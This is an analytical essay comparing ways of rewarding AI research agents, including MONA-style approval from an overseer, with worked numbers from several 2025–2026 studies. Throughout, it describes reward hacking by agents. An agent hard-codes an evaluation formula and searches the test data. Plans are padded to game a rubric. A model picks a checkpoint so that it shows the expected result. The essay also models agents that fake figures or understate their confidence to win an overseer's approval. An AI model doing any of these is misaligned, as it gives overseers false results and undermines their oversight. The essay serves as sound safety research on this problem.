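Si and colleagues gave the models two tasks. The pretraining task was to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight processors. To keep the experiments equally long, they gave each run 25 minutes during the search and scored it by the loss it reached. The maths task was to improve the method for training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and the score was the trained model's accuracy on validation problems.

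The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, the model produced some ideas by varying earlier ones that had beaten the baseline. For the rest, it read a random sample of earlier ideas with their scores and had to propose something different. The share of variants started at half and grew.

| | Baseline | Best result from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths task: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
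| Pretraining task: time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result on the maths task comes from a Stanford class given the same assignment, and the human result on the pretraining task comes from a long-running public leaderboard. The 69.4% is the highest score among 500 ideas, picked using the same validation problems that produced the score, so it is probably a few points too high, but luck can't explain a gain of 21 points.

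In a smaller test of how much the models gained from reading results, GPT-5 proposed 240 ideas for the pretraining task without seeing any scores, and another 240 in three rounds of search. The search ideas were about as good as the others in the first round and clearly better from the second round onwards. GPT-5's weights were not updated, so the improvement came from what was in its context. The search program also contributed by choosing which results GPT-5 saw.

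### Training that favoured safe ideas

Si and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-30B, for the reinforcement learning experiment. Its average accuracy on the maths task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and its average reward on the pretraining task rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best idea in each round didn't get better over training on either task.

The ideas also became much less varied. In the first round of the pretraining task, 51 of 128 ideas made one of two simple changes, either using a different normalisation layer or averaging recent checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 did. The model also reasoned for less time before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, and the researchers think this taught the model to keep things simple.

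The reward on the pretraining task discouraged ambitious ideas because a crash lost far more than an improvement gained. The reward was one divided by the loss, so an idea that only matched the baseline loss of 3.255 earned 0.307. The best idea from the whole search, with a loss of 3.141, would have earned 0.318, and an idea that crashed earned 0. A model whose ideas were as good as the search's best, but crashed more than 3.5% of the time, would earn less on average than a model whose ideas always ran and only matched the baseline. Fewer crashes could account for the entire rise in average reward. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the share that ran would have had to increase from 63% to 80% to produce that rise.

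The loss of variety may therefore come from this particular reward rather than from outcome rewards in general. Penalising the model for repeating ideas from the previous round kept its ideas varied but didn't make them much better. A variant that also put earlier results in the prompt had shown no clear gain when the researchers stopped it.

These experiments don't show that reading results works better than being rewarded for them. The search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are much stronger than the trained model, Qwen3-30B. The trained model also couldn't read earlier results in the main experiment, so the comparison changes two things at once. And the search selected on outcomes too, because it built new ideas from the winners. But training had more attempts, testing about 10,000 ideas on the maths task compared with 500 for the search.

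### Training on the problem itself

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison and found that training on outcomes helped a great deal. Its method, TTT-Discover, continues training an already trained model on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model, gpt-oss-120b, proposes 512 solutions, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the weights. The 50 rounds cost around \$500, and the researchers keep only the best solution.

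One of their problems was to write a fast program for a calculation used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They ran the method with various parts removed, each time with the same model and 25,600 attempts. The table gives the running time of the best program from each run, in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts start from earlier solutions |
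|---|---|---|
| **Fixed weights** | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| **Weights trained to raise the average reward** | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| **Weights trained to favour the best solutions** | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions cut the running time by 61% without any training. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no difference, much as in the Stanford project, but training that favoured the best solutions cut the time by a further 42%. Neither kind of training helped much when the model had to start from scratch. These figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little, and the researchers note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. The right-hand column also reflects the effect of selecting earlier work as well as showing it to the model, because the program mostly picked high-scoring solutions to start from.

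The successful version maximises what the researchers call an entropic objective. For a given starting point, with reward $R$ and a positive number $\beta$, it is

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

The exponential gives very high rewards far more weight than moderate ones. Suppose a safe approach always earns 1, while a risky one earns 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training favours the safe approach, because it averages 1 and the risky one averages 0.2. The entropic objective favours the risky approach when $\beta$ is above about 2.2.

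An objective that favours the best result suits discovery, where one excellent solution is worth more than many decent ones. But the risky approach it favours could just as well be a fake that a checker catches nine times in ten. That checker would discourage faking under ordinary training but not under this objective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues worked on problems where a program can check a solution quite thoroughly, and they had outside experts or competition organisers review the winning solutions.

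On other problems, the advantage over a fixed model varied:

| Problem | Fixed model, best of 25,600 | Fixed model with evolutionary search | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| An autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Removing noise from data on single cells (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

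On the cell data, a search with fixed weights achieved nearly all the improvement. The comparison is also a little unfair to the evolutionary search, because its prompts grew so long that many of the model's answers were cut off. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the cell result, warned that better scores on such measures don't always lead to new biological insight.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a newer method in which a small model proposes high-level changes and a much larger model writes the solutions. Test-time training updates only the small model, which takes less compute than adapting the larger one. The reward is still the score of the finished solution.

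### Small trained models against large fixed ones

Reward can also make up for a large difference in model size. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* trained a three-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 tasks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Its best solutions were on average 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked inside a search program with its weights fixed. The smaller model won on eight of the 12 tasks.

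The comparison favours the small trained model, because the score on the test data was both the training reward and the final measure, and the researchers reported the best of 128 solutions. The model it was compared with, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also dates from 2024. Still, the small model improved a lot with training. On a leaf-classification task where lower scores are better, it scored 0.884 with fixed weights and the same search program, and 0.124 after training.

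The researchers also compared training with and without feedback in the prompt. In the full version, the model spent half of its training attempts reading one of its earlier solutions and the program's output, including the accuracy, and trying to improve that solution. Training with feedback gave better final results on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 8%. So an agent that already receives an outcome reward can still benefit from reading its results.

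Early versions of the training produced two kinds of bad behaviour. Quick experiments were collected sooner than slow ones, so they had more influence on the model's weights, and on one task the agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second. The researchers corrected this by making longer experiments count more in training. On another task, the agent was supposed to learn which words in a tweet conveyed its sentiment, but it wrote the evaluation formula into its program and searched the test tweets for phrases that would score well, without training a model. The researchers blamed the sparse reward and added partial credit for steps such as loading the data and training a model.

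### Rewarding a plan before anyone runs it

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and rewarded it without running any of them. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a list of ten things a good plan should contain. The model being trained saw only the goal, and a frozen copy of it graded the plan using the list. The reward was the share of items that the plan covered without breaking general guidelines, such as one against overlooked flaws.

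This reward can't depend on experimental results, since there are none. The researchers also told the model that wrote the rubrics to leave out specific outcome numbers, because nobody could predict them from the goal. Success still affects the reward indirectly, because the machine-learning goals came from papers that leading conferences had accepted, and some rubric items describe what the original researchers did. In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that helps language models use software tools, and the rubric requires a way to decide when to stop revising it. A plan that took a different but equally good approach could lose points.

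Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals. They considered its plans sounder and more likely to lead to good outcomes. On medical and other scientific papers, a jury of language models scored the trained models' plans 12–22% higher than the starting model's.

These are judgements about plans, and a plan that looks good can still fail in practice. Si and colleagues cite their own earlier studies, in which ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. The rubric was also open to gaming. Early in the project, the plans became much longer, which made them more likely to cover any given rubric item, so Goel and colleagues imposed a strict length limit. Training also gave the model no practice at reading a result and deciding what to do next.

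### Rewarding a faithful replication

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric for the whole process. Its agent, Faraday, receives a published paper with one figure removed. It has one hour on one-seventh of a graphics processor to run a version of the experiment and produce the missing figure. Faraday has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, which writes most of the code. Faraday reads its results as it works.

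A judge built on GPT-5.5 then inspects the code, the log and the original figure. It averages five scores: how closely the new figure matches the original, how well the replication supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent acted with integrity.

The first two of these reward getting the same result as the paper, even when the original figure shows that a method failed. An agent that does everything properly but gets a different result loses points, so the reward isn't result-neutral. If it scores 0 on the first two and 1 on the other three, its total is 0.6. An agent that hard-codes the expected figure scores 1.0 if the judge doesn't notice. If the judge does notice, the agent might keep full marks for the match and the computing time and score 0.4. On these assumptions, honest work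 scores higher on average only if the judge catches more than two thirds of such fakes.

Training seems to have made the agent, Faraday, more careful. In one task, the goal was to train a network to produce regular pulses. After the first attempts failed, the coding model tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a checkpoint that showed it. Faraday's integrity scores were about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.8.

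Faraday got higher overall scores than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of tasks from fields it hadn't trained on. Its average on the new fields was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. The researchers also let Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using the judge's comments on earlier attempts. This barely narrowed the gap between GPT-5.5 and Faraday, so some of what Faraday learned from reward was evidently hard to put into a prompt.

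Most of this evidence depends on the judge that also supplied the reward. Human experts preferred Faraday to both competitors in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge's scores already showed a large advantage. On tasks where their judge and a simpler one disagreed most, that judge's rankings correlated with people's at only 0.19, though the correlation between two people's rankings was also low, at 0.30.

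Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole run in hindsight may be harder to game than a fixed test, because the judge can respond to whatever the agent did. Farquhar and colleagues instead preferred foresight approval, because an agent can fake what an overseer sees in hindsight. Faraday's behaviour is encouraging, but it doesn't show which view is right, because nobody trained a version without the two scores that depend on the result.

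### Reading results and interpreting them

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* shows that an agent can use experimental results badly even when it is free to read them. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

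The agents handled the engineering well, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Their first ideas were similar to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them synthetic or chosen by hand, and dropped the ones that failed. Since they tried their most ambitious ideas first, they were left with their weakest ones.

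In the learning-rate example, suppose the new schedule lowers the average loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the agent runs each schedule once, the better one will look worse 24% of the time, compared with 6% if it runs each five times. An agent that abandons an idea after one bad comparison of single runs will therefore discard about a quarter of its real improvements of this size, even if it reads every loss correctly.

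One of the two questions was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables had changed in character. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own automated reviewer had made nearly the same criticism, that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish such a general claim. The agent responded to criticisms like this by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it had the time and money to run a better test. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

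Nobody rewarded these agents for good results during the project. They accepted failure too easily and reported it honestly, which is roughly what one might fear under a result-neutral reward. Such a reward can't be the cause, though, because Opus 4.8 wasn't trained that way. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

The sample was small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Stronger models have come out since. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about rapid AI progress, and say that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions. They add that more targeted training might overcome these weaknesses.

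### Adding a reward for sound methods

*SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a small student project at Stanford, trained several versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same biological data analyses, changing only the reward. One version was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Others also received a small reward at each step, either for code that ran properly and used real data or for a valid method, such as choosing a suitable statistical test and correcting for the number of tests.

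| Reward | Correct answers after training | Share of an independent rubric satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Correct answer and working code | 20.8% | 45.2% |
| Correct answer, working code and valid method (fixed rules) | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Correct answer and valid method (judged by a small model) | 36.1% | 52.2% |

The rubric came from a separate benchmark and covered the whole analysis. The untrained model satisfied 22.1% of it, so rewarding only the answer hardly improved how the agent worked, while all the step-by-step rewards improved it considerably. The differences in correct answers are less reliable because there were only 24 test tasks, and scores before training ranged from 12.5% to 29.2% even though every version began as the same model.

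The step-by-step rewards also kept the agent learning when it rarely succeeded. Ma's training program compared six attempts at a time and could not learn from a group if all six earned the same reward. When an agent succeeds 20% of the time, all six attempts fail in 26% of groups. At a success rate of 5%, this happens in 74% of groups. Training on answers alone produced a usable update in only about 37 of 60 steps, while training with rewards for methods produced one in all 60. Research questions are often this hard, so an agent may learn least from outcome rewards on the questions it is worst at.

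Ma never removed the reward for the final answer, so the project can't show what happens without that reward. The reward also depended on whether the answer was correct rather than favourable, so an agent that had to count the genes affected by a drug gained nothing by reporting too many.

### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question is a version of Ma's with two changes: some agents get no reward for success, and some can't read their results. Researchers would start with four copies of one model and train them on the same tasks, with the same number of experiments and weight updates. Each copy's reward would be

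$$R = M + A + c\,S$$

where $M$ is an overseer's score for the method, given before the experiment runs, $A$ is the accuracy of the report when checked against the log, and $S$ is the measured improvement. The weight $c$ is 1 for the copies that are rewarded for success and 0 for the others.

| Copy | Reads its results | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $M + A + S$ |
| 2 | Yes | $M + A$ |
| 3 | No | $M + A + S$ |
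| 4 | No | $M + A$ |

Copies 2 and 4 still need a reward, because otherwise the experiment would compare training with no training. Copies 3 and 4 can't report numbers they haven't seen, so a program would have to insert the results into their reports. Copies 3 and 4 could still rig an experiment or tamper with a measurement, but only copies 1 and 2 could invent a result. The comparison between copies 1 and 2 matters most.

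The tasks could be like the learning-rate problem, with five-minute runs. In some of them, the researchers would make sure beforehand that the change under study made no difference, to see whether the agents reported this. They would calculate $S$ from the output of an evaluation script that the agent could edit, since they couldn't learn much about faking if it had no way to improve $S$. All four copies would get the same instructions. The researchers would decide in advance which checkpoint to test, so that they couldn't pick one for its good results.

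To measure research quality, the researchers would give the trained agents new kinds of tasks, rerun their recommended changes with fresh seeds and a clean evaluation script, and record the true improvement. They should report the average and best results separately, since training raised only the average in the Stanford project. Experts who didn't know which copy of the agent did the work could judge whether it chose sensible experiments and gave up on ideas for good reasons. To measure faking, auditors would compare the reports with the logs, look for edited scripts and check whether the baselines were fair.

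Testing a copy 430 times would be enough to tell a 5% rate of faking from a 10% rate, but all the results would come from one set of weights. Another round of training might turn out differently, so each of the four arrangements needs perhaps five separate training runs. A training run with 50 updates, 64 episodes per update and 20 five-minute experiments per episode would use about 5,300 processor-hours, and all 20 runs would use about 107,000. That is less than four times the maximum of about 29,000 that Si and colleagues could have used in their single training run on the pretraining task.

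If copy 2 found improvements as large as copy 1's and faked fewer of them, the reward for success would be increasing faking without improving the research. If copy 2 faked less but found smaller improvements, developers would learn how much research performance they had to give up to reduce faking. If both copies faked equally often, that would suggest the faking came from the instructions or from habits learned in earlier training. Telling those two causes apart would require a model that had learned its skills only by imitation. With a released model, the experiment could test only whether research needs its own reward for success.

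## Whether an agent indifferent to success would choose useful experiments

Until somebody runs that experiment, we can only argue about how much would be lost by removing the reward for success. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) that the loss could be enormous. He was discussing an idea he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The idea is essentially MONA with an overseer who checks only some of the steps, and Byrnes later added “MONA” to his title.

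Byrnes agrees that such training would avoid accidentally reinforcing harmful behaviour in the real world, but he objects that it may make an AI less capable. He imagines one company that trains this way and a rival that trains however it likes, and asks how much more capable the rival's AI would be. For the systems of 2023, he thought the rival's AI might be no more capable, or even less so. For much more advanced systems, he suspected that an AI trained this way couldn't accomplish anything significant.

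### Byrnes's argument

An agent indifferent to success has no stake in what its actions lead to, except where the overseer foresees it. This makes it stranger than an employee who doesn't care about the company, since even a lazy and corrupt employee expects to see the boss again next week. In Byrnes's analogy, you write each email believing that the world will end just before you press Send. You believe your boss will then judge whether sending the email would have been right for the project, and send you to heaven or hell. The world doesn't end, but you believe the same thing about the next email.

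The overseer also knows less about the project than the agent does. Suppose an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. To judge this, the overseer would need to know a lot about the design so far, as well as some metallurgy. Byrnes thinks that because the agent isn't trying to advance the project, the overseer has to be able to pick the useful proposal out of thousands or millions of similar-looking ones, not just find it reasonable. That might require redoing much of the project.

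Experiments and other ways of gathering information make this worse, because their value depends on what the agent doesn't know. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI system working on cheaper laser sensors for cars proposes to buy a safety standard for \$225, saying that it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit, though it may already know. The overseer can ask whether a person would be unsure, but that doesn't show whether the system is. Training can therefore favour purchases because they look informative to the overseer, but not because they resolve the agent's own uncertainty. It also can't favour a good step whose reasons the overseer can't follow.

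Byrnes had in mind an AI that learns a model of the world and uses reinforcement learning both to choose actions and to predict which ones will bring reward, roughly as he thinks the human brain does. He warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models, and worried that he hadn't looked hard enough for good answers to his objections.

If he is right, an agent could put in less effort, lose the ability to choose the best experiment, or miss strategies that would surprise its overseer. Reading experimental results makes up for some of these losses better than others.

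### Two tests that look equally informative

Suppose the agent has just seen the new learning-rate schedule produce a loss of 3.32 and is considering two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is that the learning rate drops too early, which the agent thinks is 50% likely. Hypothesis B is that the code implements the schedule correctly, which the agent thinks is 95% likely because it tested the code that morning. It has time for a decisive test of only one hypothesis.

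The usual measure of what a test is worth is its expected information gain, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) traces to Lindley's work in 1956. For a decisive test of a hypothesis with probability $p$, the gain in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 1 bit for A and 0.29 bits for B, so the agent should test A.

An overseer who doesn't know about the morning's work might give each hypothesis a 50% probability and expect 1 bit from either test. If approval equals expected information, and the agent currently picks each test half the time, the push towards testing A is $0.25 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. If the overseer knew the agent's real probabilities, which give the other test an expected 0.29 bits, the push would be $0.25 \times (1 - 0.29) = 0.18$.

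If the overseer asked the agent how sure it is and based the approval on the answer, training would teach the agent to understate its confidence. An agent that is 95% sure and proposes to test B would earn 0.29 if it said so and 1 if it claimed to be 50% sure.

### Effort

An agent with no stake in a project can still work hard within a single step. Byrnes expects it to learn to think well before each proposal, and even to notice what it is confused about, because this leads to proposals the overseer likes. But it may not sustain effort across many steps, such as by returning to an idea after it has failed twice.

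Reading results doesn't make an indifferent agent put in this effort. A loss of 3.32 is evidence that the schedule failed, but it gives the agent no reason to try another schedule. The research agents that left 59% of their model budget unspent could read every result they produced.

A pretrained model may already have a reason to keep experimenting, because it tends to pursue whatever goal it is given in its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 worked for days to raise its score on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem, although nobody was training it on that score. Training on an overseer's approval needn't remove this tendency, because the average update is zero if the overseer approves equally of continuing and stopping.

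But a slight, consistent preference for stopping would gradually weaken the agent's habit of continuing after a failure. Suppose the agent continues 80% of the time, and the overseer rates a tidy stop 0.05 higher because it is easier to defend. With a step size of 1, about 130 average updates would reduce this to 50%. An overseer who wants persistence has to approve of it explicitly.

Byrnes doubts that the agent would stay indifferent. Predicting the future helps the agent predict what an overseer will approve of, because the overseer is also trying to predict the future. The agent's expectations about the future would therefore tend to correlate with reward, and he thinks the agent would probably come to care about some of the things it expects. He treats this as a safety problem and leaves it out when estimating how much less useful the agent would be, by assuming that the training works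 as intended. If the agent did come to care about some outcomes, it would be more useful than he estimates, but less safe.

How much less safe the agent would be depends on what it came to care about. If it wanted to know whether the schedule lowers the loss, it would have a reason to run another experiment but no reason to edit the evaluation script.

### Letting the overseer read the results

The overseer can be much better informed than in the example of the two tests. Under MONA, the overseer can't base approval on the observed consequences of the action under review, but may read all earlier results. An overseer who reads the morning's test logs might give hypothesis B a 90% probability. The test of B is then worth 0.47 bits, and the push towards testing A is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.47) = 0.13$, about three-quarters of what it would be if the overseer knew the agent's exact probabilities.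 Both the agent and its overseer can therefore learn from results in the context.

For agents that operate a computer, one of MONA's developers has suggested relaxing the rule slightly so that the overseer also sees the immediate result of an action. Some mistakes also matter little, since an overseer that approves a click on the wrong link can approve going back at the next step.

Byrnes describes the missing context as intuitions that exist only in the agent's head. This is less of a problem for a language model with fixed weights, because everything it has learned during the episode is in its context, which a second model can read. The objection is stronger against an AI that keeps changing its weights as it works, because nobody can hand over what it has learned as a document. It also applies to human overseers, who can't read the logs of hundreds of experiments for every step they rate.

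The overseer may only need to compare a few proposals, rather than find one good one among a million. Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, describes an audit in which the AI generates a few alternative next steps. The overseer questions it closely about its reasoning and rates the alternatives without knowing how any of them would turn out. For training to work, the overseer only has to tend to prefer the better ones. If the overseer prefers the better of two kinds of experiment 60% of the time, an agent that starts by choosing the better kind half the time would choose it 90% of the time after about 66 average updates.

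Farquhar and colleagues found some support for this in the task where an agent can block a camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Letting it look somewhat further ahead restored good performance without bringing back reward hacking, even when the noise was large.

An overseer's random errors average out over training, but the errors that come from lacking context are systematic. If the overseer always mistakes hypothesis B for an open question, more training won't correct this. The agent also can't choose a good experiment unless it is among the alternatives. A model that has read thousands of papers will often suggest a sensible one, but a system that learns from scratch may not.

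This last point is close to the main disagreement between Byrnes and Karnofsky, who exchanged long comments before Byrnes wrote his critique. Byrnes thought Karnofsky was hoping that advanced AI would get most of its ability from learning to predict text, whereas Byrnes expected reinforcement learning to be far more central. Karnofsky called this a legitimate disagreement, but thought the safety argument would hold even for an AI trained entirely by reinforcement learning, as long as training rewarded each step only for how reasonable it looked. His reply doesn't address the objection about cost. Today's leading models fall between the two expectations, with extensive pretraining on text followed by extensive reinforcement learning.

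### Judging a proposal without having thought of it

MONA's developers rely on the idea that people can recognise good research they couldn't have come up with. Lindner told Filan that when he advises students, he often reads a proposal and thinks that someone should definitely do it, although he would never have thought of it himself. He therefore expects that his feedback could train an agent to be much better at research than he is, and that feedback from stronger researchers could make it better still.

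How far this holds depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly optimistic about empirical work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can often test only by thinking about it. He also points out that people judging a colleague's work usually have some evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research. An overseer has no such assurance about an agent whose training rewards it for looking good at the next step.

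The learning-rate agent is at the easy end of this range. Its experiments are short and the measure is clear, so an experienced overseer could probably judge most of its proposals. Even then, plans can look better than they are, as Si and colleagues found when people carried out ideas generated by language models.

### Honest probabilities without a reward for success

Rewarding accurate forecasts separately from the choice of experiment partly solves the problem of the agent that claims not to know. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) builds 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6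 Sol could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were so badly calibrated that they scored no better than always answering 50%.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with the reward

$$r = 1 - (p - \theta)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if a direct test supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. An agent that is 95% sure of hypothesis B expects 0.95 for saying so and only 0.75 for claiming to be 50% sure. As with world modelling, a correct forecast of failure earns as much as an equally confident forecast of success.

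The trained models' probabilities were much more accurate than those of either frontier model. Igoe and colleagues then used a trained model to choose experiments, with a separate calculation that estimated how informative each experiment would be. Experiments chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information each as those chosen by the best frontier model. The frontier models chose experiments in response to a prompt, so some of the gain may come from the calculation rather than the training. Still, the trained model helped choose informative experiments without needing a stake in the outcome.

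*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. A language model proposes experiments or questions, and a separate step picks the one with the highest expected information gain. As a shopping assistant, the system asked more informative questions and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted.

These results weaken Byrnes's claim that nobody can get an agent to choose experiments according to its own uncertainty, but they don't settle the matter for open-ended research. Igoe and colleagues supplied the hypotheses and drew the results from existing data, so the model didn't have to work out which questions were worth asking. When they trained a version of the model on two of their three fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still on roughly the right scale, but it was much worse at telling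 which hypotheses were true. The agent also has to be rewarded only for accuracy. If it earned credit for proposing informative tests as well, it could again gain by exaggerating its doubts.

A developer could instead reward the agent for correct final answers, so that training also reinforces the choice of experiments that led to them. Suppose an exercise requires the agent to finish by stating a probability for each of two hypotheses, A and B, and the developer knows whether each is true. Under the same scoring rule, the agent expects to score 0.75 on A and 0.95 on B without testing either. A decisive test of A would raise its expected score by 0.25, while a decisive test of B would raise it by only 0.05. Training on the total score would teach the agent to test A, even if no overseer knew what the agent was unsure about.

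As in Tajwar and colleagues' bandit game, the agent gains from finding the answer, whatever it is. Byrnes's problem therefore comes from cutting off credit for later outcomes, which MONA does but a result-neutral reward doesn't have to. In real research, though, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a developer who rewarded conclusions that seemed correct would again be rewarding something the agent could fake.

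### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a program trained with MONA would find such a move "difficult, if not impossible" to learn, because no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. Byrnes treats the move as the standard example of an effective action that people can't understand. He thinks careful overseers with AI assistance would reduce the loss of such actions but not eliminate it.

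Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging to MONA than it seems. When Lee saw AlphaGo's move, he thought about it for a long time instead of dismissing it, and the commentators seemed to partly understand it. They wouldn't have played it themselves, but an overseer only has to judge a move that is already on the board. Filan thinks a top professional of the time might have rated it highly, though a strong amateur wouldn't have.

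Filan was more troubled by some of the Go programs' later discoveries, opening moves that looked wrong until a player followed the game about ten moves further. Ten moves is a small part of a typical game of around 200, so an overseer who could look that far ahead might still have approved of them. He suggested testing this by training a Go program on approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how much better than its overseer it would become. Lindner liked the idea. He accepted that a program trained this way would miss some exceptional moves, but thought it could still play well above human level.

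Unlike a Go player, who can't take back a bad move, a research agent can often try a strange idea in five minutes and then revert it, so the overseer only needs to believe that the idea is worth five minutes. If a schedule that nobody understands lowers the loss to 3.20, both the agent and the overseer can see that, and the next experiment no longer depends on intuition. Reading results can therefore restore surprising strategies whose benefits show up in a quick test.

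Expected information gain undervalues long shots, so the overseer has to allow for them. Suppose a strange schedule has a 2% chance of lowering the loss by 0.10, while a familiar tweak has a 50% chance of lowering it by 0.002. Testing the schedule would yield an expected 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for the tweak. But the schedule's expected improvement is 0.002, twice that of the tweak. The better measure here is the value of information, which *Model Discovery Agent* traces to Howard's work in 1966 and defines as the expected gain from seeing a result before making a decision.

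Results can also count against a surprising strategy. Suppose a new optimiser, a new schedule and a new tokeniser would work very well together, but each change makes the loss worse until all three are in place. The agent and the overseer both see the loss rise to 3.35 after the first change and 3.38 after the second, so the overseer has less reason to approve the third change than the first. Rewarding the agent for a low final loss could reinforce the whole sequence if the agent ever tried it by chance.

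The same reward could reinforce a sequence of steps that ended in a leak of the validation text. Farquhar and colleagues point out that move 37 was certain to be good if it won the game, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. But when a research agent takes steps that nobody understands and the loss falls to 3.20, it may have made a discovery or found a flaw in the measurement, and people can't always tell which.
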